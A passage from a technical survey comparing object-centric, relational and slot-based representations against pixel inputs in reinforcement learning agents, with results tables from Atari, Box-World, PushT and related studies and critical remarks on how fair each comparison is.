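Symbols can combine in new ways, as words do, so an agent can describe an unfamiliar situation with familiar parts. A new player quickly notices that the paddle and ball in Pong resemble those in Breakout, but DQN does not represent the two games in a way that makes them look alike. Classical AI programs also used symbols, but programmers wrote them by hand, so the symbols had meaning only for the programmers. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem. Garnelo and colleagues wanted a neural network to solve this problem by learning the symbols from images.

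They tested a prototype on a small collecting game. The agent is a plus sign that moves up, down, left or right. Touching a cross earns a point, touching a circle costs one, and the object then disappears. In some versions the objects form the same grid in every game, and in others their positions are random. The prototype works in four steps:

1. An autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct images, trains on 5,000 random pictures of the game. Places where its features respond strongly mark the objects, and the program sorts them into types by their pattern of responses.
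2. The program tracks each object from one frame to the next, using its distance moved, its type and its number of neighbours.
3. It replaces the objects' positions with the offsets between pairs of nearby objects and ignores pairs that are too far apart.
4. It keeps a separate table of Q-values for each pair of object types. To act, it adds up the values from all the pairs in range and picks the action with the highest total.

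Garnelo and colleagues measured the share of crosses among all the objects an agent collected, so an agent that ignores shape scores about 50 per cent. On the fixed grid, DQN reached 100 per cent and the prototype only 70. With random positions, DQN stayed around 50 per cent and the prototype reached about 70. When the agents trained on the fixed grid and then played random layouts, the prototype still reached about 70 per cent, while DQN did no better than chance.

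DQN got its perfect score by learning to move diagonally down the grid along a path that touches only crosses, a strategy that is useless when the layout changes. The prototype couldn't do better than 70 per cent partly because it ignored distant objects and could get stuck among circles.

The comparison also favours the prototype in some ways. DQN trained for 100,000 steps (1,000 epochs of 100), while Atari agents usually train for millions. Garnelo and colleagues accept that DQN might eventually learn the random version if trained on it. They left the autoencoder's 5,000 training pictures out of the learning curves because the autoencoder needs training only once for all versions of the game.

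The game is very simple. It has three shapes on a plain background, so one convolutional layer is enough to tell them apart, and only the agent moves. The only relation that matters is each object's position relative to the agent, and the designers built it into step 3.

### The same game with better credit

d'Avila Garcez, Dutra and Alonso (2018), in *Towards Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Common Sense*, removed perception from the problem altogether. They gave their learner the type and position of every object, and the program converted the positions into offsets from the agent. They then made two changes to the learning method.

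One change concerns credit. In the 2016 system, when the agent picks up a cross, every table of Q-values in use receives the reward, including the table for a circle that happens to be two squares away. In the new version, a reward other than zero updates only the values for the object at offset (0, 0), which is the one the agent is touching. The other change makes near objects count for more when the agent chooses an action:

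action = argmaxₐ Σₖ Q(sₖ, a) / dₖ²

Here sₖ is the offset between the agent and object k, and dₖ is the distance between them. An object one square away has a weight of 1, and an object three squares away has a weight of 1/9.

When this learner was trained on the fixed grid and tested on random layouts, nearly 100 per cent of the objects it collected were good ones. The paper compares this with 70 per cent for the 2016 prototype and 50 per cent for DQN, figures from Garnelo and colleagues. The results come from different experiments, and the earlier prototype had to find the objects in pictures, which the new learner did not have to do.

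The more informative comparison is with d'Avila Garcez and colleagues' own simplified copy of the 2016 system, which received the same exact offsets but lacked the two changes. It scored 15 per cent, which is below chance because the agent collected nothing in many runs. Each change helped by itself, but only the two together gave high scores in all the tasks. Giving the agent the relevant relation as input was therefore not enough, because it also had to connect each reward to the right object.

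The percentage can also overstate performance, because an agent that takes one good object and then stops scores 100 per cent. For this reason, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues also reported total points, but they had no totals for the 2016 systems on this test.

In another test, the learner trained on a tiny layout where moving up and then right led to the good object. In a second layout, the same route ran through a bad object, and the learner took it every time. It had never moved up from directly below a bad object, so its table had no learned penalty for that move. A person who knew that bad objects reduce the score would avoid them from any side. The learner had the right symbols, but it had learned a separate value for each combination of offset and action.

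### Objects as extra layers of the image

Another approach keeps the image and adds information about objects to the network's input. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds one channel to the colour image for each object that a detector finds. Every algorithm tested did better with the channels than without them.

*Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Davidson and Lake, 2020) studied this idea in one game, Frostbite. The player builds an igloo by jumping between drifting ice floes while avoiding dangerous animals and, if possible, eating fish. Davidson and Lake wrote rules that pick out eight kinds of object by colour and screen position, and gave each kind its own mask. They trained Rainbow, the improved version of DQN, for 10 million steps, with ten runs for each kind of input. The table shows the average score, with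 the standard error, after one and seven days of play at human speed.

| Input | After 1 day | After 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 2,443 ± 661 | 9,748 ± 1,652 |
| Pixels and eight masks | 2,352 ± 617 | 14,277 ± 1,282 |
| Eight masks only | 2,428 ± 612 | 14,698 ± 2,038 |
| Pixels and one mask for everything that moves | 4,426 ± 585 | 13,169 ± 1,209 |

The masks raised the final score by nearly half, and adding the image to the masks brought no further gain. The masks didn't speed up learning during the first day, except when all moving objects shared one mask. Davidson and Lake conclude that object representations alone won't make agents learn as people do. They also suggest that a separate mask for each object type helps more than a single shared mask, but the difference is smaller than the standard error.

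The masks probably also add some information. The program computed them from the full-resolution colour frame, while the pixel agent received a smaller greyscale version. Some of the gain may therefore come from colour and higher resolution.

Davidson and Lake also removed one mask at a time from trained agents. Scores collapsed without the mask for the player, the land, the floes or the igloo, even for agents that still had the picture. Removing the mask for edible animals raised the median score of agents that had only masks, perhaps because they stopped chasing bonus points and finished more levels.

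In another test, Davidson and Lake edited single screens and recorded how much reward each agent expected. When they surrounded the player with fish, which are worth points, the pixel agents' estimates fell and the mask agents' rose. When they added an alien from Space Invaders, the mask agents expected more reward if the alien was in the mask for edible animals and less if it was in the mask for dangerous ones. But a person had decided which mask the alien belonged in, so the test shows that the agents can use a label on an unfamiliar object, not that they can work out the label themselves.

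The last edited screen required a comparison between objects. The player stood on a single floe surrounded by crabs, and Davidson and Lake added more floes that either led to land or did not. Knowing what each object was didn't help the agents much in working out where the floes led. Their estimates hardly differed between floes that offered an escape and floes that left the player to die, and only one comparison, for the agents with both pixels and masks, was statistically significant.

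### Blanking out everything else

*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of presenting the same objects. Its method, OCCAM, keeps the image format but removes the background. Two of its four versions, object masks and binary masks, are the masked images from the HackAtari tests. Object masks show the objects as they look, while binary masks show only their positions. Class masks add a different shade for each type of object, and planes put each type in a separate layer, as Davidson and Lake had done.

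They also trained agents on a "semantic vector", a list of numbers giving each object's position, size and other properties. All agents trained with PPO for 40 million frames, with three runs each. The next table shows scores for some of the games, in tests without the randomly repeated actions that Atari experiments often add.

| Game | Pixels | Planes | Object vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 565 | 526 | 199 |
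| Boxing | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| Breakout | 290 | 380 | 49 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,174 | 7,188 | 1,697 |
| Riverraid | 7,849 | 7,954 | 3,934 |
| Space Invaders | 543 | 988 | 378 |
| Pong, opponent's paddle freezes | −4 | 12 | −21 |

The object vector did worse than pixels in seven of the ten original games with results for both. The planes contain much the same facts about position and type, yet they matched or beat the pixels in most games. Blüml and colleagues say the vector did poorly because it removes spatial dependencies, but it still contains the positions, so it would be more accurate to say that they are harder for the network to use. The difference may come from weight sharing, as it may have in Conserva and colleagues' games, because the planes pass through convolutional filters and the vector doesn't.

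The same reasoning may apply to Pong. Agents with the vector lost every point when the opponent's paddle froze, while agents with object masks still scored 20 out of 21. Blüml and colleagues suggest that convolution favours comparisons between neighbouring things, and the ball is next to the agent's paddle when it matters most. They conclude that an agent can avoid the Pong shortcut without a full symbolic description. The evidence comes from three runs, and results with binary masks and planes varied widely between them.

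Removing the background can hurt performance when the background matters. In Riverraid, the player flies along a river, and the masks leave out its banks. The masked agents still scored as well as the pixel agent in the original game, probably because they could learn the river's course through play. When the researchers straightened the river, the pixel agent's score dropped from 7,849 to 6,689, and the score of the masked agent with planes dropped from 7,954 to 2,932.

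The journal study *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2026) supports giving agents object channels alongside raw pixels rather than in place of them. Agents given both learned from less play and were more robust to altered games than agents given only pixels.

### From objects to relations to actions

SCoBots, the agents whose readable policies exposed the Pong shortcut, go further and compute relations before the policy starts. Delfosse and colleagues write the process as a chain:

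sₜ → Ωₜ → Γₜ → aₜ

The state sₜ consists of the last few frames, Ωₜ is the list of objects with their properties, Γₜ is the list of relations, and aₜ is the action. Fixed functions compute Γₜ from Ωₜ. Their outputs include the distance between two objects, the signed distance along each axis, speed, and the name of an object's colour. PPO trains a small neural network to choose actions from the relations, and a program then converts the network into a decision tree. In one branch of the tree for a skiing game, for example, the agent goes right when the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

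On nine Atari games, SCoBots did at least as well as pixel agents, and they did better on five. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations and left only the objects, this clearly hurt the neural network in one game, Seaquest, but it hurt the decision tree in six. A neural network can subtract two coordinates, whereas each branch of a decision tree tests a single number. Without the relation, a tree needs a separate threshold for every position of the player to decide whether a flag is more than 15 pixels to the right.

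The scores don't measure the effect of the input alone, because people also removed objects and relations they thought irrelevant and, in some games, gave these agents additional rewards. In the skiing game, the original reward for passing between the flags arrives only at the end. With additional rewards for speed and for progress towards the flags, SCoBots matched human scores. Without them, SCoBots did worse than random play, as did the pixel agents, which never received the additional rewards.

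### Positions measured from the player

*Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) isolates the effect of a relation better than the earlier work because it compares agents that receive the same objects from the same source and differ only in the reference point for the objects' positions.

The usual object list contains absolute coordinates, measured from a corner of the screen. The new method picks one object as an anchor, usually the player, and measures everything else from it. If object i has position pᵢ and velocity vᵢ, and the anchor has position p_a and velocity v_a, the agent receives

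Δpᵢ = R(pᵢ − p_a) and Δvᵢ = R(vᵢ − v_a).

R rotates the result to match the direction the anchor is facing. In Atari games, characters have no meaningful heading, so R does nothing and the formula is a plain subtraction. The object's type does not change.

In Asterix, the player moves between rows and collects items such as cauldrons. Suppose that Asterix is at (1, 0), written as row and column, and a cauldron is at (1, 5). In another scene, Asterix is at (3, 4) and the cauldron at (3, 9). In absolute coordinates the two inputs share no numbers in the same place, but the offsets are identical:

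(1, 5) − (1, 0) = (0, 5) and (3, 9) − (3, 4) = (0, 5).

The agent should go right in both scenes. An agent given offsets from the anchor has to learn this once, while an agent given absolute coordinates has to learn it for each row and column or work out the subtraction itself. Using offsets discards the anchor's position on the screen, though the agent can often recover it from objects that never move. The offset between any two other objects is unchanged, because (pᵢ − p_a) − (pⱼ − p_a) = pᵢ − pⱼ.

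Five kinds of agent trained with PPO on 13 Atari games for 40 million frames, with five runs each. The object lists were processed by either a dense network, which has a fixed input slot for each object, or a transformer. The transformer applies the same weights to every object and uses attention to compare them, so the order of the list doesn't matter. The transformer with anchored positions is called ORBiT.

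The table shows the interquartile mean of the human-normalised scores. It then shows what percentage of its score each agent lost, without further training, after each of three changes: shifting the whole picture, shuffling the object list, and switching to altered games from Blüml and colleagues' HackAtari suite.

| Agent | Score | Loss, shifted | Loss, shuffled | Loss, altered games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
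| Pixels, convolutional network | 0.69 | 88 | not applicable | 7 |
| Absolute positions, dense network | 0.62 | 44 | 85–93 | 62 |
| Absolute positions, transformer | 0.54 | 50 | about 0 | 30 |
| Anchored positions, dense network | 0.77 | 5 | 85–93 | 7 |
| Anchored positions, transformer (ORBiT) | 1.10 | about 1 | about 0 | 4 |

Both agents with absolute positions did worse than the pixel agent, even though their input gave the exact position of every object. Both agents with anchored positions did better than the pixel agent, though the dense network only by a small margin. In this experiment, object inputs beat pixels only when they encoded the relation that matters.

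That conclusion applies to lists of objects. The Frostbite masks and the OCCAM planes often beat pixels without an anchor, but they went into a convolutional network, which compares neighbouring things by design. A list of coordinates has no such built-in comparison, so the anchor has to provide it.

The losses under shifting mostly confirm what can be proved in advance. When the whole scene moves, the objects' offsets from the anchor stay the same, so shifting can't affect an agent that uses anchored positions. The altered games are a harder test because their objects change behaviour or disappear.

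### Where the gain comes from

The average of 1.10 hides large differences between games. The pixel agent outscored ORBiT in 8 of the 13, though often by less than the spread between runs, and the two tied in Freeway. ORBiT won clearly in Asterix (213,542 against 2,800), Gopher (7,985 against 1,149) and Tennis (18 against −6), and also led in Breakout. The interquartile mean ignores the most extreme scores, so Asterix doesn't dominate it directly, but a few games still determine which agent comes out ahead.

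The Asterix scores also suggest why the transformer gained 0.56 from the anchor while the dense network gained only 0.15. Switching from absolute to anchored positions raised the dense network's score only from 1,226 to 1,265, but raised the transformer's from 10,848 to 213,542. A dense network learns separate weights for each slot, so what it learns about a cauldron in slot 4 doesn't carry over to a cauldron in slot 7, even at the same offset. The results of shuffling the list support this explanation.

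Some of the 0.56 may come from a weak baseline. The transformer with absolute positions did worse than a dense network with the same input. It averaged −11 in Boxing, while the dense network scored 93. The researchers used standard training settings for every agent without tuning them, so a tuned transformer might have closed part of the gap without an anchor.

ORBiT lost 4 per cent on the altered games, much less than the 30 per cent lost with absolute positions but similar to the pixel agent's 7 per cent. The pixel agent's loss is surprisingly small compared with the large drops in the original HackAtari study. The ten alterations used here include almost no changes to colour or appearance, which hurt pixel agents most, and the interquartile mean leaves out the worst results. In a new Ms. Pac-Man maze, ORBiT's score fell from 2,449 to 214, and the pixel agent's fell from 3,907 to 466.

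When the opponent in Pong became invisible, the pixel agent in this study still scored 17, the same as before, whereas Delfosse and colleagues had earlier found that pixel agents dropped to the level of random play. The training set-ups differ, and it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results. In this study, the agents with absolute positions collapsed from 18 to about −20, while those with anchored positions did not.

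The method also works outside Atari. In a simulated game of table football, the researchers used the ball as the anchor, and the agents learned by playing against themselves. Of the 50,000 goals scored in matches between ORBiT and the transformer with absolute positions, ORBiT conceded 73.

### Choosing the wrong anchor

The researchers built another game, Tag, to test how much the choice of anchor matters. The player steers around a square arena with sides of 10 units and tries to get within 1 unit of a moving target. Five other objects, the distractors, move in the same way and differ from the target only in type. Two landmarks stand still. Objects in Tag face a particular direction, so the input also rotates with the anchor. If the anchor is at (x_a, y_a) and faces in direction θ, an object at (x, y) gets the coordinates

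x′ = (x − x_a) cos θ + (y − y_a) sin θ

y′ = −(x − x_a) sin θ + (y − y_a) cos θ.

For example, if the player is at (2, 2) facing up and the target is at (2, 5), then x′ = 3 and y′ = 0, so the target is three units straight ahead. A player at (6, 4) facing right with a target at (9, 4) gives the same values. The player acts by accelerating and steering, so these coordinates are directly relevant to its choice of action. The target is to the left when y′ is positive and to the right when it is negative.

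The table shows how many times each agent caught the target in 500 steps.

| Anchor | Transformer | Dense network |
|---|---|---|
| Player | 22.4 | 21.6 |
| Target | 20.7 | 10.3 |
| Landmark | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| Distractor | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| None (absolute positions) | 1.8 | 5.6 |

With the player as anchor, the simple network did almost as well as the transformer, so nearly all the benefit in Tag comes from the coordinates. With a distractor as anchor, both networks did worse than with absolute positions. The list still contained both the player and the target, and subtracting their positions gives the offset between them, but the networks didn't learn to use this information in 3 million steps.

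Measuring positions from a fixed landmark gave about the same results as using absolute positions, even though it makes the agent as immune to shifts of the whole scene as measuring from the player does. The improvement therefore comes from placing objects relative to the thing the agent controls or pursues, not from that immunity.

ORBiT also handled different numbers of objects. After training with five distractors, it caught the target about 22 times whether there were zero, one, five or ten distractors.

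### Perception for free

These comparisons are arguably unfair to the pixel agents. ORBiT, SCoBots and the object vector read positions from the game's memory, so they never had to find objects in an image, while the pixel agents had to learn both perception and control from the same reward. If an agent with a perfect object list scores higher, part of its advantage comes from perfect perception, and the comparison leaves out the work of building a system that can perceive that well.

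This objection applies to comparisons with pixel agents, but not to comparisons between object agents. The transformers that scored 0.54 and 1.10 both had perfect perception, so the difference between them comes from the coordinates. The lists with absolute positions scored below pixel agents despite this advantage, which makes their low scores more striking.

To estimate the effect of imperfect perception, Delfosse and colleagues made the object detector miss 5 per cent of objects and added random errors of about 3 pixels to the positions. Neural versions of SCoBots learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo. Random errors are probably less harmful than those of a real detector, which may miss the same small object every time. Delfosse and colleagues also mention earlier work in which performance dropped when a detector trained without labels replaced the memory readings at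 test time.

The other part of the objection, that a person decided what mattered in each case, is harder to answer. Davidson and Lake wrote the rules for the Frostbite masks, people removed irrelevant objects for SCoBots, and the ORBiT researchers picked the anchor by hand. In most games the anchor is easy to choose because it is the object the agent controls. Naming that object is a small hint, and an agent might identify it by checking which object moves when it acts. But table football needed the ball as its anchor instead of one of the eleven figures, and in Tag the wrong anchor made the method almost useless. The researchers list automatic choice of the anchor as future work. A network that takes the offsets between all pairs of objects as input would need no anchor, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of objects, and the researchers did not test such a network.

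An anchor also supplies only one kind of relation, relative position. In the small game with two keys, it would give the distance to each key but not show which key fits the door. To work that out, the agent still has to compare colours, and anchored coordinates don't make the same/different problem any easier. ORBiT also fixes its list of object types before training, so it cannot describe a new type.

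A fairer test would count the detector's training and let the agent choose the relation. The 2016 prototype came closest, since it learned its detector from pictures and used the offsets between all nearby objects without a special anchor. However, it had to distinguish only three shapes on a plain background.

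## Learning objects and relations from the image itself

The agents that gained most from objects, such as ORBiT, read them from the game's memory. An agent that receives only images must find the objects itself or work without them. Some networks compare positions in the image directly. Others first divide the image into objects, and a few then learn logical statements about what the image shows.

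### Comparing every position with every other

Zambaldi and colleagues tested learning directly from pixels in 2018 with Box-World, a game in which a key opens locks of its own colour. Each level is a 12 × 12 pixel image. A loose key fills one pixel, and a box fills two, one for the colour of its lock and one for its contents, usually another key. The agent has to open a chain of boxes to reach a white gem. Each key works once, and some boxes lead to dead ends. The agent earns 10 points for the gem and 1 for each correct box. If it opens a wrong box, it loses 1 point and the level ends.

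The agent processes the picture as follows:

1. Two small convolutional layers produce a vector of features for each position, and the program adds the position's coordinates. The network treats every position as a possible object.
2. Three learned linear maps turn the vector at position i into a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. (These keys are unrelated to the keys in the game.)
3. The network computes a weight for every pair of positions, wᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d), where d is the length of the key vectors. The softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1 over j.
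4. Position i receives the weighted sum Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ. A small network processes this sum and adds the result to the position's own vector.
5. The agent may repeat steps 2 to 4 with the same weights, so that later rounds can relate the results of earlier comparisons.
6. The network takes the maximum of each feature over all positions, and dense layers turn these maxima into action probabilities and a value.

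Step 3 is a close relative of the product uᵀv, which lets a linear predictor tell matching colours from different ones.

The control agent replaced steps 2 to 5 with three to six blocks of two convolutional layers each. By the receptive field formula, each unit in its last layer covers a patch 15 to 27 pixels wide, which is wider than the room, so a small receptive field can't explain the agent's results.

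Both agents trained on chains of one to four boxes with up to four dead-end branches. Random play solved 2.3 per cent of the one-box levels and none of the four-box levels. The table shows the percentage of levels each agent solved. Neither agent had further training before the last three tests.

| Test | With attention | Convolution only |
|---|---|---|
| Levels like those in training | over 98 | under 75 |
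| Chains of 6 boxes | over 88 | 5 |
| Chains of 8 or 10 boxes | over 88 | 0 |
| Key–lock pairs never needed in training | 97 | 13 |

One round of comparison was enough when the dead-end branches were short, but longer branches needed more. Zambaldi and colleagues also inspected the weights from step 3. They found that most of each key's weight in one set was on the locks it could open, even when the colours of keys and locks were arbitrary codes.

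The test with new pairs is easier than it sounds. The agent had seen those pairs during training, though only on dead-end branches, and it presumably knew each colour from other pairs. The result shows that it could recombine familiar colours, but not that it could match a key to a lock of an unfamiliar colour. The longer chains are stronger evidence, because training never required more than four boxes.

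Perception is also very easy in Box-World because each object fills one or two pixels, so a position and an object are nearly the same thing. This is not true of ordinary pictures, and Kim and colleagues' relation network gained little from comparing positions. The advantage of attention shrank outside Box-World. On seven small scenarios from the strategy game StarCraft II, the agent with attention won clearly in one (736 points against 602), led by less than 5 per cent in four and tied in one. The control agent scored higher in the remaining one, 5,055 against 4,906, although Zambaldi and colleagues write that attention did at least as well in all seven.

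### Sorting an image into slots

If positions are poor stand-ins for objects, a network can first group the positions. The usual method is Slot Attention, from 2020. It starts with a grid of convolutional features and a fixed number of vectors called slots. The designer usually allows one slot for each object that could appear and one for the background. The slots provide the queries, and the positions provide the keys and values. The weight that slot i gives to position p is

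wᵢₚ = exp(qᵢ · kₚ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(qⱼ · kₚ / √d),

where the sum runs over the slots. In the Box-World agent, the weights sum to 1 over the positions that one position is compared with. Here they sum to 1 over the slots at each position, so a patch that belongs strongly to one slot contributes little to the rest. The network updates each slot from the features it has claimed and repeats the step, typically three times. A decoder then rebuilds the picture from the slots, and the error in this reconstruction trains the whole system without labels or rewards.

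The result is an unordered set of unnamed vectors. Unlike an object list, it has no explicit types or coordinates, so later layers still have to learn how to interpret each vector.

### Relations between discovered objects

Finding objects is useful for relations only if a network can then compare them. Puebla and Bowers (2024), in *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks*, tested this with four tasks from research on animals:

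- In match-to-sample, the network picks which of two shapes is the same as a third.
- In same-different, it judges whether two shapes match.
- In the second-order task, it judges whether two pairs show the same relation, for example whether both pairs match.
- In relational match-to-sample, it picks which of two pairs shows the same relation as a third pair.

They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 and six networks that have some way of separating objects, ten times each, on the closed curves of the SVRT puzzles. They then tested all seven on 13 kinds of shape that were absent from training. The table gives the average accuracy on the new shapes, where guessing would score 50%.

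| Network | Match-to-sample | Same-different | Second-order | Relational match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.1 | 68.9 | 66.3 | 62.6 |
| Slots and a relation network | 81.7 | 67.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Slots compared by dot products | 83.4 | 73.9 | 65.4 | 62.5 |
| OCRA, which looks at one region at a time | 86.4 | 75.9 | 60.7 | 55.5 |
| GAMR, which stores what it has looked at | 81.2 | 79.8 | 72.3 | 69.2 |
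| Recurrent vision transformer | 81.7 | 67.5 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| Vision transformer pretrained with CLIP | 72.2 | 72.7 | 71.8 | 70.7 |

On the easiest task, all six beat ResNet-50, five of them by at least 16 points. On the two hardest, only GAMR and the CLIP network beat it. The network that combined slots with a relation network couldn't learn those two tasks even on familiar shapes. Maps of which pixels influenced its answers mostly highlighted the objects, so it had probably found the shapes but failed to compare the relations between them. Its relation network compares pairs of slots only once, which may not be enough for a relation between relations, just as one round of attention wasn't enough for the longer branches in Box-World.

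Training on more kinds of shape didn't solve the problem either. Puebla and Bowers repeated the tests with ResNet-50, GAMR and the CLIP network. GAMR did best, but its accuracy dropped markedly on shapes it hadn't been trained on, especially in the two tasks that compare pairs. They also tested the Emergent Symbol Binding Network, which had earlier seemed to generalise same/different perfectly on a set of 100 icons. It couldn't learn the task from the SVRT curves, and they traced its earlier success to a shortcut in the icon set.

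### Whether better slots make better plans

These tests had no actions or rewards. An agent can also use slots in a world model, a network that predicts what happens after an action. The agent tries out sequences of actions in the model and carries out the most promising one.

Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026), in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, varied the quality of the slots and kept the prediction network and the search for actions the same. In their main task, PushT, a round agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The models learn from recorded demonstrations. The search then looks for actions that minimise

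J = (1/K) Σᵢ ‖ẑᵢ − zᵢ‖²,

where ẑᵢ is the predicted content of slot i, zᵢ is its content in a picture of the goal, and K is the number of slots.

They took snapshots of one slot encoder at different stages of training and trained a world model on each. Success in PushT correlated at 0.96 with a standard measure of how cleanly the slots separate objects, though the gains levelled off once separation was good. Later snapshots may also be better in other ways, such as recording position more precisely, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of separation.

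The agent succeeded in 84.7 per cent of trials with the best encoder and 74.7 per cent with an older one, whose slots split objects and mixed them with the background. Adding the agent's own position as an input, and an objective that hides some slots and predicts them from the rest, raised success with the older encoder to 85.3 per cent. A little of the true state therefore helped make up for poor perception.

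In a second task, where a robot arm moves a cube, the benefit of better slots levelled off much earlier. Random actions already succeed in 48 per cent of trials on this task, and the measure of slot quality mostly reflects the large, easily separated arm rather than the small cube that matters.

Nazirjonov and colleagues used LeWM as a pixel baseline. It learns its whole encoder from the recordings and summarises the image in one vector. When they changed the colours of objects in PushT, LeWM's success collapsed, while the slot model lost the least. DINO-WM, which has no slots and predicts the features of a pretrained vision network patch by patch, was nearly as robust as the slot model. The slot encoder starts from similar pretrained features, which the researchers regard as the main source of the robustness. Every model failed when the objects changed shape. A differently shaped block also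 moves differently when pushed, so the models may have failed as much at predicting physics as at vision.

### Slots in agents that plan and learn from reward

Two systems from 2026 add reinforcement learning and plan with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores sequences of actions in a learned model, mostly along the branches that look best.

The first, ObjectZero, offers the cleaner comparison with pixels. Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, built it by taking an image-based agent, EfficientZeroV2, and replacing its convolutional parts with a frozen slot encoder and networks that process pairs of slots. They left nearly all other settings alone. ObjectZero predicts the next content of slot i as

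ŝᵢ′ = node(sᵢ, a, Σⱼ edge(sᵢ, sⱼ, a)),

where a is the action, the sum runs over the other slots, and edge and node are small networks shared by all slots.

In one task, a robot finger has to touch a target object before it touches any distractor. In the other, an arm has to lift a block. In both tasks, ObjectZero either learned faster or performed better than the model-free agents with slots. It performed comparably to EfficientZeroV2 in the first task and nearly the same in the second. Slots therefore brought no clear gain over pixels when the rest of the agent was almost unchanged.

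The second system, COMET, gives each slot a relevance score between 0 and 1 and scales the policy's attention by it. In *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues (2026) compared it on eight tasks with several agents that use slots and with UniZero, an image-based agent with the same training pipeline. COMET had the highest average score early in training. In the two tasks that require comparing objects or their properties, both of which have simple images, it learned faster and reached a higher final score than the others. This is the best evidence here that slots can help an agent learn a relation from images.

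COMET did only moderately well at lifting a block and pushing a cube. Vakhitov and colleagues think this is probably because the encoder sometimes put the cube and the background in the same slot. Another slot-based agent, OCDreamer, did better on these tasks with the same encoders, so some designs are less affected by bad slots than others.

The early lead also relied on extra training data. For the three tasks with more realistic pictures, the slot encoders first trained on 300,000 to 500,000 images from random play, while the agents themselves trained for 500,000 to 1 million steps. The score seems to include only the agents' steps, which favours COMET over UniZero because UniZero has no pretrained encoder.

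### Discovered objects against perfect ones

In *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) measured how much of the benefit of perfect object information remains when the agent has to find the objects itself, which comparing slots with pixels doesn't show. They used SCoBots, the agents that compute named relations from an object list, and replaced the list from the game's memory with the output of a detector trained without labels.

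The detector learns to reconstruct screens as objects on a background, with additional training signals from motion. Its training data consists of 2,048 short sequences of random play. A clustering algorithm sorts the detected objects into types, and a simple tracker follows them between frames. PPO then trains a small network on the relations, and a program converts this network into if-then rules. The table shows the best score from four configurations for each kind of input. The maximum score is 21 in Pong and 100 in Boxing.

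| Input | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Objects from the game's memory | 19.0 | 97.0 |
| Discovered objects | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Discovered objects, policy converted to rules | 14.4 | 51.8 |
| Image | 16.4 | 90.3 |

In Pong, agents using discovered objects scored about as well as agents using the image. In Boxing, agents using perfect objects beat those using the image by 7 points, but with the detector's errors they scored 25 points below them. Each score comes from only five test episodes, so the small differences in Pong mean little, but the difference in Boxing is much larger than the spread between episodes.

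Judging by the detector's accuracy, we would expect the opposite. By the usual measure of how many objects it finds and labels correctly, it did best in Boxing and slightly worse in Pong, where it often missed the ball. Finding a boxer is probably easier than locating one precisely enough to land a punch. The accuracy test also left out the tracker, which supplies the speeds. The strong correlation in PushT may therefore not hold elsewhere, because a good detection score in one task doesn't guarantee useful objects in another.

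Grandien and colleagues did not train an agent on Skiing, because the game is hard even for pixel agents. On average, the detector found and labelled only about four of every five objects in Skiing, and it labelled many trees as the player. That error would badly affect an agent like ORBiT, which measures every position relative to the player, because mistaking a tree for the player would make every offset wrong.

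The Boxing result suggests that a real detector's errors do more harm than the random errors Delfosse and colleagues tested on SCoBots. Agents using discovered objects have matched good image-based agents more often than they have beaten them, and none of these results comes close to ORBiT's improvement over pixels. The exceptions are tasks with simple pictures, such as the comparison tasks, where the encoder separates objects cleanly. The gains disappear when the encoder loses a small object, merges it with the background or places it imprecisely. None of these studies tests an agent that combines discovered objects with anchored positions, so nobody has measured how much of ORBiT's advantage would remain with discovered objects.

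### Learning what a predicate means

Three other systems express what matters in a scene as predicates, which are statements that are true or false, such as "the player is left of the ladder". *BlendRL* (Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) combines rules over predicates with a pixel policy. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent learn what the predicates mean. *STRIPS-WM* (Ajith and Chamzas, 2026) learns both the predicates and the effects of actions from images. The table compares these systems with the SCoBot that finds its own objects.

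| System | What it learns | What a person, a program or a language model supplies |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end SCoBot | Object detector, object types, policy | Screen areas to search, number of objects per type, relation functions |
| BlendRL | Pixel policy, weights of the rules, when to rely on the rules | Objects; predicates, their code and the rules, written by GPT-4o |
| GRAIL | Meaning of each spatial predicate in each game, pixel policy | Objects; list of predicates, rules and a first draft of each meaning |
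| STRIPS-WM | Predicates, conditions and effects of actions, image classifier | A fixed set of numbered actions and recordings that cover the task |

BlendRL computes its action probabilities as

π = β · π_pixel(x) + (1 − β) · π_rules(z),

where x is the image, z is the object list and β is a learned weight that depends on the situation. In Kangaroo, one rule moves the player right if it is left of a ladder on the same floor. A second set of rules shifts control to the pixel policy when a monkey or a coconut is close.

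BlendRL's human-normalised score in Kangaroo was 4.74, compared with 0.26 for a pixel agent trained with PPO and 0.98 for DQN. In the same order, the scores were 0.95, 0.15 and 0.61 in Seaquest, and 0.48, 0.28 and 0.04 in Donkey Kong. On altered versions without enemies or barrels, the PPO agent scored zero in all three games, while BlendRL still earned points, though its scores varied widely between runs.

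The gain can't come from objects alone, because GPT-4o in effect supplied much of the strategy. In Seaquest, the PPO agent shot sharks and never refilled its oxygen, while BlendRL has a rule for going up when the oxygen is empty. The researchers deliberately left some things out of GPT-4o's instructions, such as the fact that the player can punch monkeys, and the pixel policy had to learn those from reward.

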